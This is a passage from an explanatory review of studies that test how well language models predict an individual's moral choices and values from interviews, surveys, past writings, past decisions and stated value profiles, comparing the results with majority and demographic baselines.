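Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested value-laden decisions directly. They recruited 46 adults, mostly in their twenties, from North America and China. In an interview of about an hour, an AI interviewer asked each person ten open questions about subjects such as their fears, relationships, value conflicts and sense of meaning, then three to five follow-ups based on their written answers. It then produced a summary of the person.

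Each participant then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans or what to do with a suspect when the evidence is insufficient. GPT-5 predicted the answers from different parts of the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer among other participants | 40.7% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
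| The ten main answers | 39.5% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model's default predictions reflected something about how people in general answer such questions. Adding the full interview transcript raised accuracy by only 0.8 points over that default (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 4.1).

The model also had to quote passages that supported its predictions, but a quotation from the person does not show that their evidence improved the prediction. On the multiple-choice dilemmas, the model was right 44.5% of the time when it cited a follow-up answer and 39.7% of the time when it cited only the main answers. The majority baseline also did better, by 7.3 points, in the cases where the model cited a follow-up answer, so those cases were easier to begin with.

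### Two audits of the errors

A model can make a wrong prediction because the interview lacks relevant evidence, or because the model overlooks or misinterprets evidence that is there. Su and colleagues examined which of these happened on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas, where the model made 453 wrong predictions from the full interview. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the errors and support its claims about the transcripts with exact quotations.

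In the informed audit, the auditor saw the transcript, the person's real answer, and the model's prediction and reasoning. It looked for a passage that would lead a careful reader to favour some options over others. In 85% of the errors, the auditor found no such passage. In another 3.8%, the model had missed the relevant passage, and in 4.4% it had failed to combine evidence from different parts of the interview. In the remaining 6.8%, the model had found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion.

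Knowing the answer can distort this kind of judgement. The auditor found evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones, perhaps because a passage looks more relevant once you know it points to the right answer. The researchers therefore ran a blind audit, in which the auditor saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas. The auditor found relevant evidence for 52% of all 782 combinations of person and dilemma. Most of this evidence was weak, and only nine combinations had an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma.

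This evidence predicted people's answers poorly. Where the blind auditor found some, the option it favoured matched the person's real choice only 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority baseline in the same cases. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate where the auditor had found evidence (43.1%) than where it had not (41.0%).

The blind results also imply that about half of the 453 errors occurred where the transcript seemed to contain relevant evidence. The informed auditor rejected much of this evidence because the rules excluded statements that the person's real answer contradicted and passages that supported the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Some of the 85% therefore consists of cases where the evidence looked useful but pointed the wrong way. Like the blind auditor, a system predicting Maria's judgement could detect that a passage looked relevant but not whether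 following it would lead to her answer.

A second auditor from a different model family reached similar conclusions, attributing 90.5% of the errors to missing evidence. No human checked either auditor's labels.

In the 31 errors where GPT-5 had the right passage but misread it, the model tended to favour following procedures, repairing relationships and meeting every obligation, whereas the participants had made practical compromises, withdrawn from a friendship or accepted that they could not satisfy everyone. With the friend who keeps cancelling, for example, the model chose to talk things through when the person would have pulled away. The model fell back on its defaults despite having relevant evidence, though 31 cases are too few to say how common this is.

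The interviews did help with personality. The model had two guesses at each participant's self-reported type on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types. One of the guesses was right for 33% of people when the model had the ten main answers, and for 54% when it also had the follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not "decision policies", meaning the rules people use to settle particular conflicts. The personality result supports this only modestly, because the test is crude and the model's scores on a more established personality questionnaire barely improved.

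### Five hundred answers, nineteen new studies

Survey evidence can also fail when the task changes. Participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. More than half the questions concern personality, and the rest cover background, reasoning ability, economic preferences, common biases and pricing.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share misinformation and views on fairness. For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 their earlier answers and had it complete the same tasks.

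They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's actual answer. A prediction one step away on a seven-point scale scored 83 out of 100, whereas the GSS test would have counted it as wrong. Random answers scored 62.9 on this measure.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
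| More than 500 survey answers | 74.8 | 0.20 |

The survey answers improved accuracy by only 0.2 points over demographics, a difference that chance could explain. They helped more with ranking people, but the correlation of 0.20 is still low.

As the example of Program B showed, predictions can distinguish people without coming closer to their answers. Better ranking might help a system that only has to find the people most likely to object to a policy, but it helps little when a system speaks for Maria and needs to know what she thinks.

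Even with survey answers, the model's predictions also stayed closer to the substitutes than to people's real answers. On a 100-point scale, they differed by an average of 13.2 points from its predictions based on demographics alone, 17.5 points from its default answers, and 25.2 points from the real answers. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and there was some sign that the model tended to predict the more acceptable answer.

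Peng and colleagues also tried other models and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey answers, but none did much better.

### Why the results disagree

An interview improved accuracy by about nine points over demographics in Park and colleagues' test, but by less than one point over the model default in Su and colleagues' test. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

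Sample size alone cannot explain it. Forty-six people are too few to detect a gain of one or two points, but the confidence interval in the dilemma study makes a nine-point gain very unlikely. The participants' answers also varied enough to leave plenty to predict, since the majority baseline was right only 41% of the time.

Interview length does not seem to explain it either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% from demographics. The remaining pieces came from a broad interview, so they may have been more useful than a short interview on a few subjects. But among the 46 participants who answered the dilemmas, those with longer transcripts were no easier to predict. The Twin-2K-500 participants supplied even more material, but it added little in the new studies.

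A stronger model is also an unlikely explanation, because the older GPT-4o gained 9.4 points on the GSS from the interviews, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

The type of question matters more. The GSS includes many questions about people's circumstances and how they see themselves, which a conversation about their lives is likely to cover. In a dilemma, a person has to choose between things they care about. An interview may show that Maria values both honesty and loyalty without showing which she would give up when they conflict. The economic games support this explanation, because transcripts from the same people produced a large gain on the GSS but none on the games.

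Accuracy probably also depends on how similar the evidence is to the question. In the revised GSS test, the model was given a person's answers to closely related questions. For example, it had their view of sex between teenagers when it predicted their view of sex before marriage. The 2024 paper includes a stricter test on 100 people, which removed all questions in the same category as the one the model had to predict. GPT-4o then reached 76% of retest agreement, compared with 82% when it had the related answers and 71% with demographics alone. The two tests used different people and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about half of the benefit of survey answers came from questions close to the one in the test.

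The existing studies cannot fully separate these two explanations, because the dilemmas differed from the GSS questions both in content and in how closely they resembled the evidence. A cleaner test would be to predict people's answers to some dilemmas from their answers to others.

Many of the dilemma answers may also have been unpredictable by any method. Su and colleagues did not ask people the same questions twice, so they could not measure retest agreement. But they included five pairs of dilemmas that posed the same trade-off in different ways, and people took the same side in only 33% of pairs. People can have good reason to change their answer when the details change, so this figure is not a direct measure of noise. Still, if people had no firm policy on these trade-offs, a better interview could not have uncovered one.

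### Asking about the trade-offs themselves

If ordinary interviews miss how people resolve conflicts, an interviewer could ask about conflicts directly. Su and colleagues recommend using short scenarios that resemble the decisions a system will have to predict, and asking people what they have done instead of what they think they should do. An interviewer might ask Maria about a time she had to choose between protecting someone and respecting their choice.

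Su and colleagues have already made a first attempt at this. In their study, 26 participants answered four fixed questions about real conflicts, as well as follow-ups that the AI interviewer adapted to each person. One fixed question was about a time when money, time or other people's expectations had forced them to compromise on something they cared about. Another was about a principle they usually followed and a time they had broken it.

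These questions did not measurably improve accuracy. It was 39.1% with the ten main interview answers alone and 39.4% with the four fixed questions added. With the adaptive follow-ups instead, it was 40.2%, a difference well within chance. The model quoted the new material in 59% of its predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, but those predictions were hardly more accurate than the ones that relied on the main answers.

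This was not a strong test of the recommendation. Participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, and their replies were somewhat shorter than those to the adaptive questions. The fixed questions were also very broad. An answer about breaking a rule about weekend work describes a real trade-off but gives little clue about whether that person would release a suspect.

There is also little evidence that adapting questions to each person solves the problem. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to an adaptive AI interview or a fixed questionnaire, then predicted their product ratings. Su and colleagues report that the predictions were equally accurate in both groups. The study concerned marketing and did not equalize the amount of information the two groups supplied, so it cannot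 rule out a benefit for moral questions. But an adaptive interviewer can easily pursue what is most striking about a person without learning anything relevant to the decision being predicted.

Park and colleagues suggest predicting generosity by having people make a series of hypothetical choices about dividing money between themselves and others. Researchers could then measure how much weight each person gives to other people's interests, instead of inferring it from a life story. They have not yet tested whether this improves predictions in the games.

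Questions closer to the target should reveal more about it but may reveal less about anything else. An interviewer who knows which decisions will come up can choose questions to suit them, while one preparing for any moral question has to guess which conflicts will matter.

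## Predicting from a person's writings and past decisions

A person's written record may already contain the conflicts that an interviewer would have to guess at, because people argue, complain and make choices without being asked. But a record can be too long to use whole. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) predicts whether a reply on Reddit would change someone's mind, and the longest history in its data has 19,583 posts and comments. Developers have three main ways to use such a record, and each loses something.

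### Retrieving, summarising and fine-tuning

Retrieval searches the record for passages that bear on the question and puts them in the prompt. The search usually turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and returns the few passages closest to the question. For a question about paying kidney donors, it might find Maria's posts about a cousin on dialysis but miss her argument about paying surrogate mothers, which is better evidence of her view of payment. The model gets only the passages the search returns, and these are too few to show whether they are typical of her. Even when no passage is relevant, the search still returns the closest matches, and the model then answers from its default.

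Past writing can mislead a model even when it is about the right subject. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) describes cases where adding a reviewer's history made predictions of restaurant ratings worse. In one, a reviewer who usually complained wrote a few words of praise. The model took the praise at face value without the history, but discounted it and predicted too low a rating when the history was included.

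Summarising the whole record into a short profile loses exceptions, conditions and dates. If Maria once wrote that she would break a promise if doing so would protect a child, but not to spare an adult's feelings, the profile may record only that she values honesty. The model default can affect the prediction twice, first when a model selects what to keep and again when a model interprets the summary.

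The second problem is serious because people disagree about what value words mean. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people label the values expressed in 5,211 social media posts. People's labels had low agreement with one another and with those of LLM-based methods. The researchers then built a system that learned from a few of each user's labels, and people agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with one another. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, found that examples of how someone had labelled the sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics of texts also helped a model predict how that person interpreted values. A profile that lists "fairness" therefore needs some evidence of what the person means by it.

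Fine-tuning can use every passage without anyone having to choose between them. But it mixes the passages together, so a developer can't easily trace an answer back to one of them, and an opinion Maria gave up in 2012 may influence the model as much as one she holds now. Where her record doesn't cover a question, the model still relies on its original training, and it may express the result in her style. The survey studies showed that fine-tuning can even reduce how much a model captures about individuals.

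### The Dennett model

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested how closely a model could imitate the prolific philosopher Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, on his works and asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers from the model to each question, without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's.

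Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, short of the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

These numbers measure whether readers could recognise Dennett's answer, not how often the model reached his conclusion. An expert might choose a machine answer because it states Dennett's view, or because it uses his kind of examples and jokes. They might also reject an answer that has the right conclusion but is badly argued.

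Fine-tuning trains a model to assign higher probability to the words an author wrote, which teaches it much more about style than about judgement. Suppose Maria has written a 200-word letter about paying kidney donors, and learning her style makes each word 10% more probable on average. The letter then becomes 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times more probable. If learning her view raises the probability of the one word that gives her verdict from 50% to 90%, the letter becomes only 1.8 times more probable. This example exaggerates the difference, because her verdict also affects the reasons she gives, but a model can improve a great deal at writing like Maria while learning little about what she would conclude.

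A question the author has already answered in print is also a poor test of extrapolation, because the model may only be reproducing an answer from its training data. For a better test, researchers could remove everything the author wrote on a subject from the training data, then have the model predict the author's verdict on it. They could compare only the predicted and actual verdicts, so that style couldn't affect the score. They would also need the model default, which here is the same model's verdict before fine-tuning.

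### Eight people's verdicts on other people's quarrels

Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *SOLAR*, came closer to such a test by predicting verdicts instead of prose. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with standard verdict codes, which the researchers reduced to "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They studied the eight most active commenters from November 2014 to June 2023, who each gave between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts.

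Their system tries to infer how a person resolves conflicts between values. An LLM first lists the values that conflict in each situation and notes which one the commenter favoured. The system then groups similar values, putting "prioritizing girlfriend's plan to cook together" under a broader label like "partner's emotional needs". For a new situation, it identifies the conflict, retrieves the five most relevant examples from that commenter's history, and has GPT-4o predict the verdict.

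The commenters differed in these trade-offs. When respect for someone's boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one commenter favoured boundaries 90% of the time and another 45%. Su and colleagues found that ordinary interviews lacked this kind of information.

The researchers scored predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts both verdicts equally. Two of the commenters chose "unacceptable" less than 8% of the time, so a program that always predicted "acceptable" would be right about 92% of the time for them, but its macro F1 would be only about 48.

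| Examples given to GPT-4o | All situations | Controversial situations | The two lenient commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's comments, chosen at random | 72.2 | 52.7 | 64.5 |
| The person's comments, chosen at random | 75.0 | 55.4 | 73.3 |
| The person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 | 72.9 |
| The same, but including both verdicts | 77.4 | 57.5 | 74.4 |
| Chosen by ten standard values | 75.8 | 55.0 | 73.0 |
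| Chosen by value trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 | 73.1 |

The first row is the most useful baseline because its comments contain nothing about the person. GPT-4o scored 72.2 there, so most of its success came from its default judgment of the situation. Random comments by the right person added 2.8 points, and choosing comments by value trade-offs added another 3.1.

For the lenient commenters, random comments raised the score by almost nine points, and choosing relevant ones instead made little further difference. GPT-4o probably needed only to learn that these people rarely blame anyone, which is a general tendency like the person signal in survey answers.

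Lee and Goldwasser suspected that the model fell back on its own judgment when the examples didn't help, and that this worked as long as most people would agree. They checked this on the controversial situations, about 45% of the test, where fewer than 70% of commenters shared the majority verdict. GPT-4o's score fell to 52.7 with other people's comments, but was 60.6 with value trade-offs. Personal evidence therefore helped more where the model's default judgment was weaker, though the model still made many errors.

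The team also fine-tuned a separate small model on each person's verdicts, using more than 1,000 per person. The best type of model scored 70.9 across all situations, lower than GPT-4o with a stranger's comments. But on the controversial situations, another type scored 60.0, almost as high as the full system. Because these models were much smaller than GPT-4o, the comparison doesn't show whether retrieval or fine-tuning is the better method.

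Strong defaults also appear outside this forum. Luttmer and co-authors showed GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That would happen if the model usually chose what most people choose. A system may therefore predict a person's choices better than a randomly chosen stranger's choices would, even if it has no information about that person.

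*SOLAR* doesn't report an important comparison, which is how well the majority's verdicts would have predicted each commenter's. Lee and Goldwasser used the majority's verdicts to identify controversial situations. They also have no measure of retest agreement, and nobody asked the eight commenters whether the extracted trade-offs were theirs. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, especially with so few people. These eight also left far more evidence than almost anyone else will.

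### Twenty choices about kidneys

Past decisions can be more useful than writing if they closely resemble the decision a system has to predict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 132 people, who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers showed eight LLMs 20 of a person's choices and had them predict the other 20 as if they were that person.

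They also fitted two simple classifiers for each person, using only the same 20 choices. One was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 50. The other was a small neural network.

| Predictor | Accuracy without the 20 choices | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
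| Average of all eight LLMs | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Four of the LLMs improved and four got worse. The classifiers did much better, so the 20 choices must have contained useful evidence that the LLMs failed to use. Ahn and colleagues' regression is evidence of the same thing, but these classifiers are stronger evidence because they used nobody else's answers. The pattern was the same in a version that let people flip a coin instead of choosing, where the classifiers reached 71% to 76% and the LLMs 43% to 54%.

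The classifiers could have succeeded without finding much that was unique to each person. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues trained models on 30 choices from each of the 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining ten. The inputs described the task and the patients but not the person choosing, so the models could learn only one rule for everybody. A fine-tuned LLM, Qwen-3-14B, reached 76.7%, and a decision tree reached 77.6%.

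A rule for everybody was therefore about as accurate as a decision tree fitted to one person. The neural network fitted to one person did about five points better than the best shared rule, though the two experiments tested different numbers of choices and are only roughly comparable. Much of what the classifiers learned from Maria's 20 choices may have been views that most people share, such as that heavy drinking counts against a patient. The researchers could check how much was specific to Maria by fitting a classifier to Ben's choices and testing it on hers.

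Rigid defaults may help explain why the LLMs did so badly. In a related test, two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. People also tended to favour the young, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. A few contrary examples may not be enough to change a model's default when it is as strict as DeepSeek's.

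All eight LLMs date from 2024 or 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost six points from the examples, so current models may use them better. Until somebody repeats the test on current models, a developer with a record of similar choices has good reason to fit a simple classifier too and compare it with the LLM. The classifier is much less useful for a different kind of question. It can't use Maria's kidney choices to predict her view of a dispute between friends, because that dispute has no ages or drinking habits to enter.

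### A moral adviser trained on one person's record

Earlier proposals for artificial moral advisers either built in a set of values or relied on users to state their own. The first approach can impose values the user doesn't share, and the second assumes that people know their own values well. Giubilini and colleagues propose a personal adviser that would instead infer values from what the user has written and done. For example, it might point out to a user that she says her career matters most to her but has turned down three promotions to stay near her parents. She could then accept that pattern or try to change it, so the adviser would also help her choose what kind of person to become.

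Maria can object to what the adviser tells her, a safeguard that prediction alone lacks, but this helps only if she can tell when the adviser is wrong. People would consult such a system mainly when they were unsure, which is when a fluent answer in their own style could be most persuasive. If the answer came from the model default, Maria might accept it as a discovery about herself. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether LLMs can give such personal moral insight, and neither the Dennett model nor the kidney experiment offers much reassurance. At a minimum, the adviser should show Maria the passages or decisions behind its claims, which is easier with retrieval than with fine-tuning.

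A second objection is that writing is selective. People write for an audience, and they may sound more forgiving to a friend than to an employer. An adviser trained only on Maria's public posts would reflect only how she presents herself in public. *Value Faces* (2026) addresses this by profiling a person's values separately in different relationships. Its prompt also instructs the model to mark a value "no data", rather than rate it low, when a conversation provides no evidence about it.

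Silence can be evidence that a person holds the view they would be less likely to state publicly. Suppose most of Maria's colleagues think paying donors is wrong, and the odds are 4 to 1 that she thinks so too. If she agreed with them, there would be a 40% chance that she had said so publicly, but if she disagreed, the chance would be only 10%. She has published nothing about it, which has a probability of 60% if she agrees and 90% if she disagrees. The odds therefore fall to 4 × 60/90, or about 2.7 to 1, and the probability that she thinks payment is wrong falls from 80% to 73%. A system could make this correction only if it knew something about when Maria keeps quiet, and her public posts are unlikely to reveal that.

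Recent writing may also be less personal because people use LLMs to polish it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three LLMs rewrite texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. The meaning stayed close to the original by an automatic measure, so a clear verdict would probably survive, but subtler signs of how strongly someone holds a view might be lost. If Maria writes with her adviser's help, some of the model's habits will enter the record that the adviser later learns from.

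Records also go out of date. Giubilini and colleagues want their adviser to follow a person's changing values, but a record contains far more old evidence than recent evidence. Retrieval can favour recent passages, though a recent joke may reveal less than an old essay. *SOLAR* doesn't show how quickly old evidence becomes less useful, because Lee and Goldwasser split each commenter's verdicts at random between training and testing the small models. A model could therefore learn from a verdict given in 2022 and then predict one from 2016. A test of the adviser would have to predict a person's judgements after a certain date using only what they wrote before it.

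## Predicting from stated values

A person can also describe their own values, so a system does not have to infer them from old arguments and choices. The description is short enough to give to a model in full, and the person can update it when they change their mind. But people usually state their values one at a time, and hard decisions involve conflicts between several values.

### From questionnaires to drafted profiles

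Many researchers use a list of values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the original ten: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people someone is close to, while universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. A later version divides the ten into 19.

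Schwartz's questionnaire describes different people and asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 6, how similar each one is to them. Some respondents rate everything highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score on each value. If Maria's average is 4.2 and she scores 5.4 on benevolence and 3.2 on power, her adjusted scores are +1.2 and −1.0. These scores show that benevolence matters more to her than most of her other values, but not that it matters more to her than to another respondent.

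People can also rank their values, or write principles in their own words, which can include conditions and exceptions. A model can instead draft a profile from someone's conversations or past ratings, and the person can correct it.

### What "family comes first" leaves open

Suppose Maria writes that family comes first, then honesty, then fairness. Her brother has injured a cyclist with his car and asks her to tell the police he was at home. Lying would protect her family, but it would be dishonest and unfair to the cyclist. Whether she would lie depends on how much each value matters to her, but her ranking gives only their order.

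| | Family | Honesty | Fairness | For lying | Against lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Second set of weights | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Both sets fit what Maria wrote, but she lies under the first and tells the truth under the second. Even exact weights would not be enough to predict her choice, because a lie to the police is a more serious breach of honesty than a lie about liking a present. And if her brother asked for the money she had saved for her daughter's education, valuing family would give her a reason to agree and a reason to refuse.

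A model that has to answer must fill in the missing weights. It may follow the top-ranked value, as the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested usually did when a ranking left the answer open, or it may use the weights it would apply to anyone. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that these default weights hardly differ between models. They gave ten models from American and Chinese companies 3,000 situations from Reddit, with possible actions that each reflected one of Schwartz's values, and counted how often each model chose each value. The results for any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, while correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Several models may therefore agree about what Maria would do only because they used the same default weights where her principle gives none.

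Scores on a values questionnaire also don't settle what a person will do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used participants' scores to work out which option their values favoured in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. It did not treat that option as a prediction of what the participant would do, because people can act differently on the same value and a single action can reflect several values.

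### Two hundred statements about one person

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can predict a person's values from a long list of their other statements. They used the World Values Survey, which has about 93,000 respondents from more than 70 countries, and turned the answers to 253 questions into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of one person's sentences and then predicted their answers to 39 other questions. The researchers ran the test on 800 respondents, using three different sets of 39 questions. The version below groups answers that lean the same way, such as "very secure" and "quite secure".

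| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The commonest answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The commonest answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| A small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

The statements improved GPT-4o's predictions by almost nine points over its default, but it still did slightly worse than the majority baseline. Every other untrained model also did worse than the baseline, including the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 64.7%. The two methods at the bottom of the table did much better, but they had other people's answers to the questions they were predicting.

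The benefit also varied by subject. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy on religious questions rose from 37% to 73%, but its accuracy on economic questions stayed at 58%. The statements could include other answers about religion, so the model may often have inferred one religious belief from another.

Accuracy also varied between continents. The small model Llama-3.1-8B did best on people from Oceania and worst on people from South America. Training it on answers from around the world narrowed the gap, raising its accuracy by 18 points in South America and 13 in Oceania. Some of the gap arose because the people in the Oceania sample, who all lived in New Zealand, gave unusually similar answers, which made each person easier to predict. To separate this effect from bias in the model, researchers could compare its accuracy in each region with that region's majority baseline.

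Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, ran a stricter test on 480 respondents from 12 countries. They hid all of a person's answers on one subject, such as religion or migration. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash act as a panel of sociologists, each summarising the person's answers on one subject. The model then predicted the hidden answers from demographic facts and the summaries of the other subjects. Its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 52.1% when it read the answers as separate sentences, the format that Jiang and colleagues used. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but by only 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt. A better profile format can therefore widen the differences in accuracy between populations.

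Wang and colleagues compared their summaries only with other kinds of profile, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries would beat the majority baseline. They also report that the model reproduced people's answers with 90.8% accuracy. Those answers had gone into the summaries, so that figure measures how well the summaries preserved them, while the 57.4% measures extrapolation.

### Putting value scores into a model

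Some methods try to change how a model answers by giving it a set of value scores, which researchers call value injection. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model for each set, using arguments labelled with the values they express. Each copy learned to write that it would make an argument if all the argument's values scored highly enough in its set, and that it would not if any scored too low. The fine-tuned models then predicted answers to a European survey with an average error of 0.099, where 0 is perfect. Models given the scores only in their prompts had errors between 0.137 and 0.221.

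The targets in this test were averages for 28 countries and for 100 clusters of people with similar scores. The test shows that value scores help predict what a group thinks, but a model could do well on it without distinguishing Maria from anyone else in her cluster.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the value scores of 152 real people. To select the values that matter for a question, their system has a model rate each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiplies that rating by the person's adjusted score. Suppose Maria asks whether to leave a secure job to care for her father, and her adjusted scores are +1.5 for tradition, +1.2 for benevolence and +0.8 for security. If the model rates their relevance at 0, 1 and 1, the products are 0, 1.2 and 0.8, so the system prompts the model to emphasise benevolence and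 security, although tradition is her highest score.

Another model rated which values the resulting advice expressed, and the researchers compared their order with the order in the person's profile.

| What the advice model was given | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Demographic facts | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| Only the values relevant to the question | 0.37 |
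| The relevant values, with fine-tuning for each value | 0.52 |

Giving the model less of the profile worked better, as long as the system chose the right part. The method worked least well for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that those values conflict with the model's cautious and caring defaults. If so, these people would get advice that fits them less well.

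Human readers noticed only a modest change, rating how strongly the advice expressed the selected values at 4.62 out of 6, up from 4.44 without personalisation, though they judged the version without fine-tuning. More importantly, the scores measure which values the advice expresses, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh were not trying to predict people's choices. A model could express Maria's concern for her father throughout its answer and still recommend something she would never do.

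### Turning ratings into a readable profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, drafted profiles from people's earlier ratings. One model reads the ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other people, reads only the description and predicts the person's remaining ratings. To find out how much the description loses, the researchers also trained a version of the second model on the original ratings and another with no information about the person. They then calculated:

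share retained = (error with no information − error with the profile) ÷ (error with no information − error with the ratings)

If the three errors were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would retain (1.00 − 0.85) ÷ (1.00 − 0.80), or 75%, of the useful information. In the four large datasets, the real figure was above 70%. The original ratings always predicted better than the profiles, and the profiles predicted better than demographic facts except on American political opinions.

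A profile can retain a high share of the useful information in a person's ratings and still predict poorly, because the ratings may contain little of it. The profile may also not be very personal. For political opinions and for ratings of toxic language, predictions were about as good when Sorensen and colleagues replaced the individual profiles with eight shared ones and assigned each person to the closest. With only two shared profiles for political opinions, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. Maria's profile may therefore predict her answers mainly by placing her in a familiar type, even if she thinks it describes her in particular.

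The moral dataset in this study also provides little evidence about individuals, because each "rater" was a single value, right or duty rather than a person, with a verdict on each of many situations. The result shows that a model can recognise a principle from the verdicts it supports. A person holds many principles at once, so it is harder to tell which of them produced a verdict.

People can also give the same answer for different reasons, as Maria and Ben do on paying kidney donors. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found this among real people who wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may pick one explanation arbitrarily in such cases.

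### What people can correct

Errors like these are a good reason to show people their profiles. *RealCompanion* (2026) had a model draft claims about people from their real conversations and then check them against the evidence. The model rejected 37% of the 7,176 claims, more than half of those because they cited no evidence. Some rejected claims recorded a person's hopes as facts. Maria could quickly spot many such mistakes in her profile, but she couldn't inspect the weights of a model fine-tuned on her letters.

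She could also change the predictions by editing the text, if the predictions depend on it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by giving a model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asking it to match them. It was correct 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the profiles seem to affect predictions in the way a reader would expect. The researchers did not test whether people felt their profiles represented them.

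In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty participants chatted with a bot for about a month, and a model then answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters as if it were each of them. Without knowing how the model had produced the answers, participants rated them from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, answers based on their Schwartz scores averaged 73%, and answers from a persona unrelated to the participant averaged 51%. People therefore see a good deal of themselves even in answers that aren't based on them.

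The model also tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Huang and colleagues found that models give self-direction high priority and tradition low priority when answering the questionnaire for themselves, so the model may have filled gaps with its own defaults. Similarly, one participant noticed that the model ranked technology and mathematics above everything else on subjects they had never discussed.

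By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can sway people's judgement of a profile, so Maria's approval is weaker evidence than her objections. People also notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. Maria might approve "family comes first" without realising that it doesn't cover lying to the police.

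### Letting the model ask

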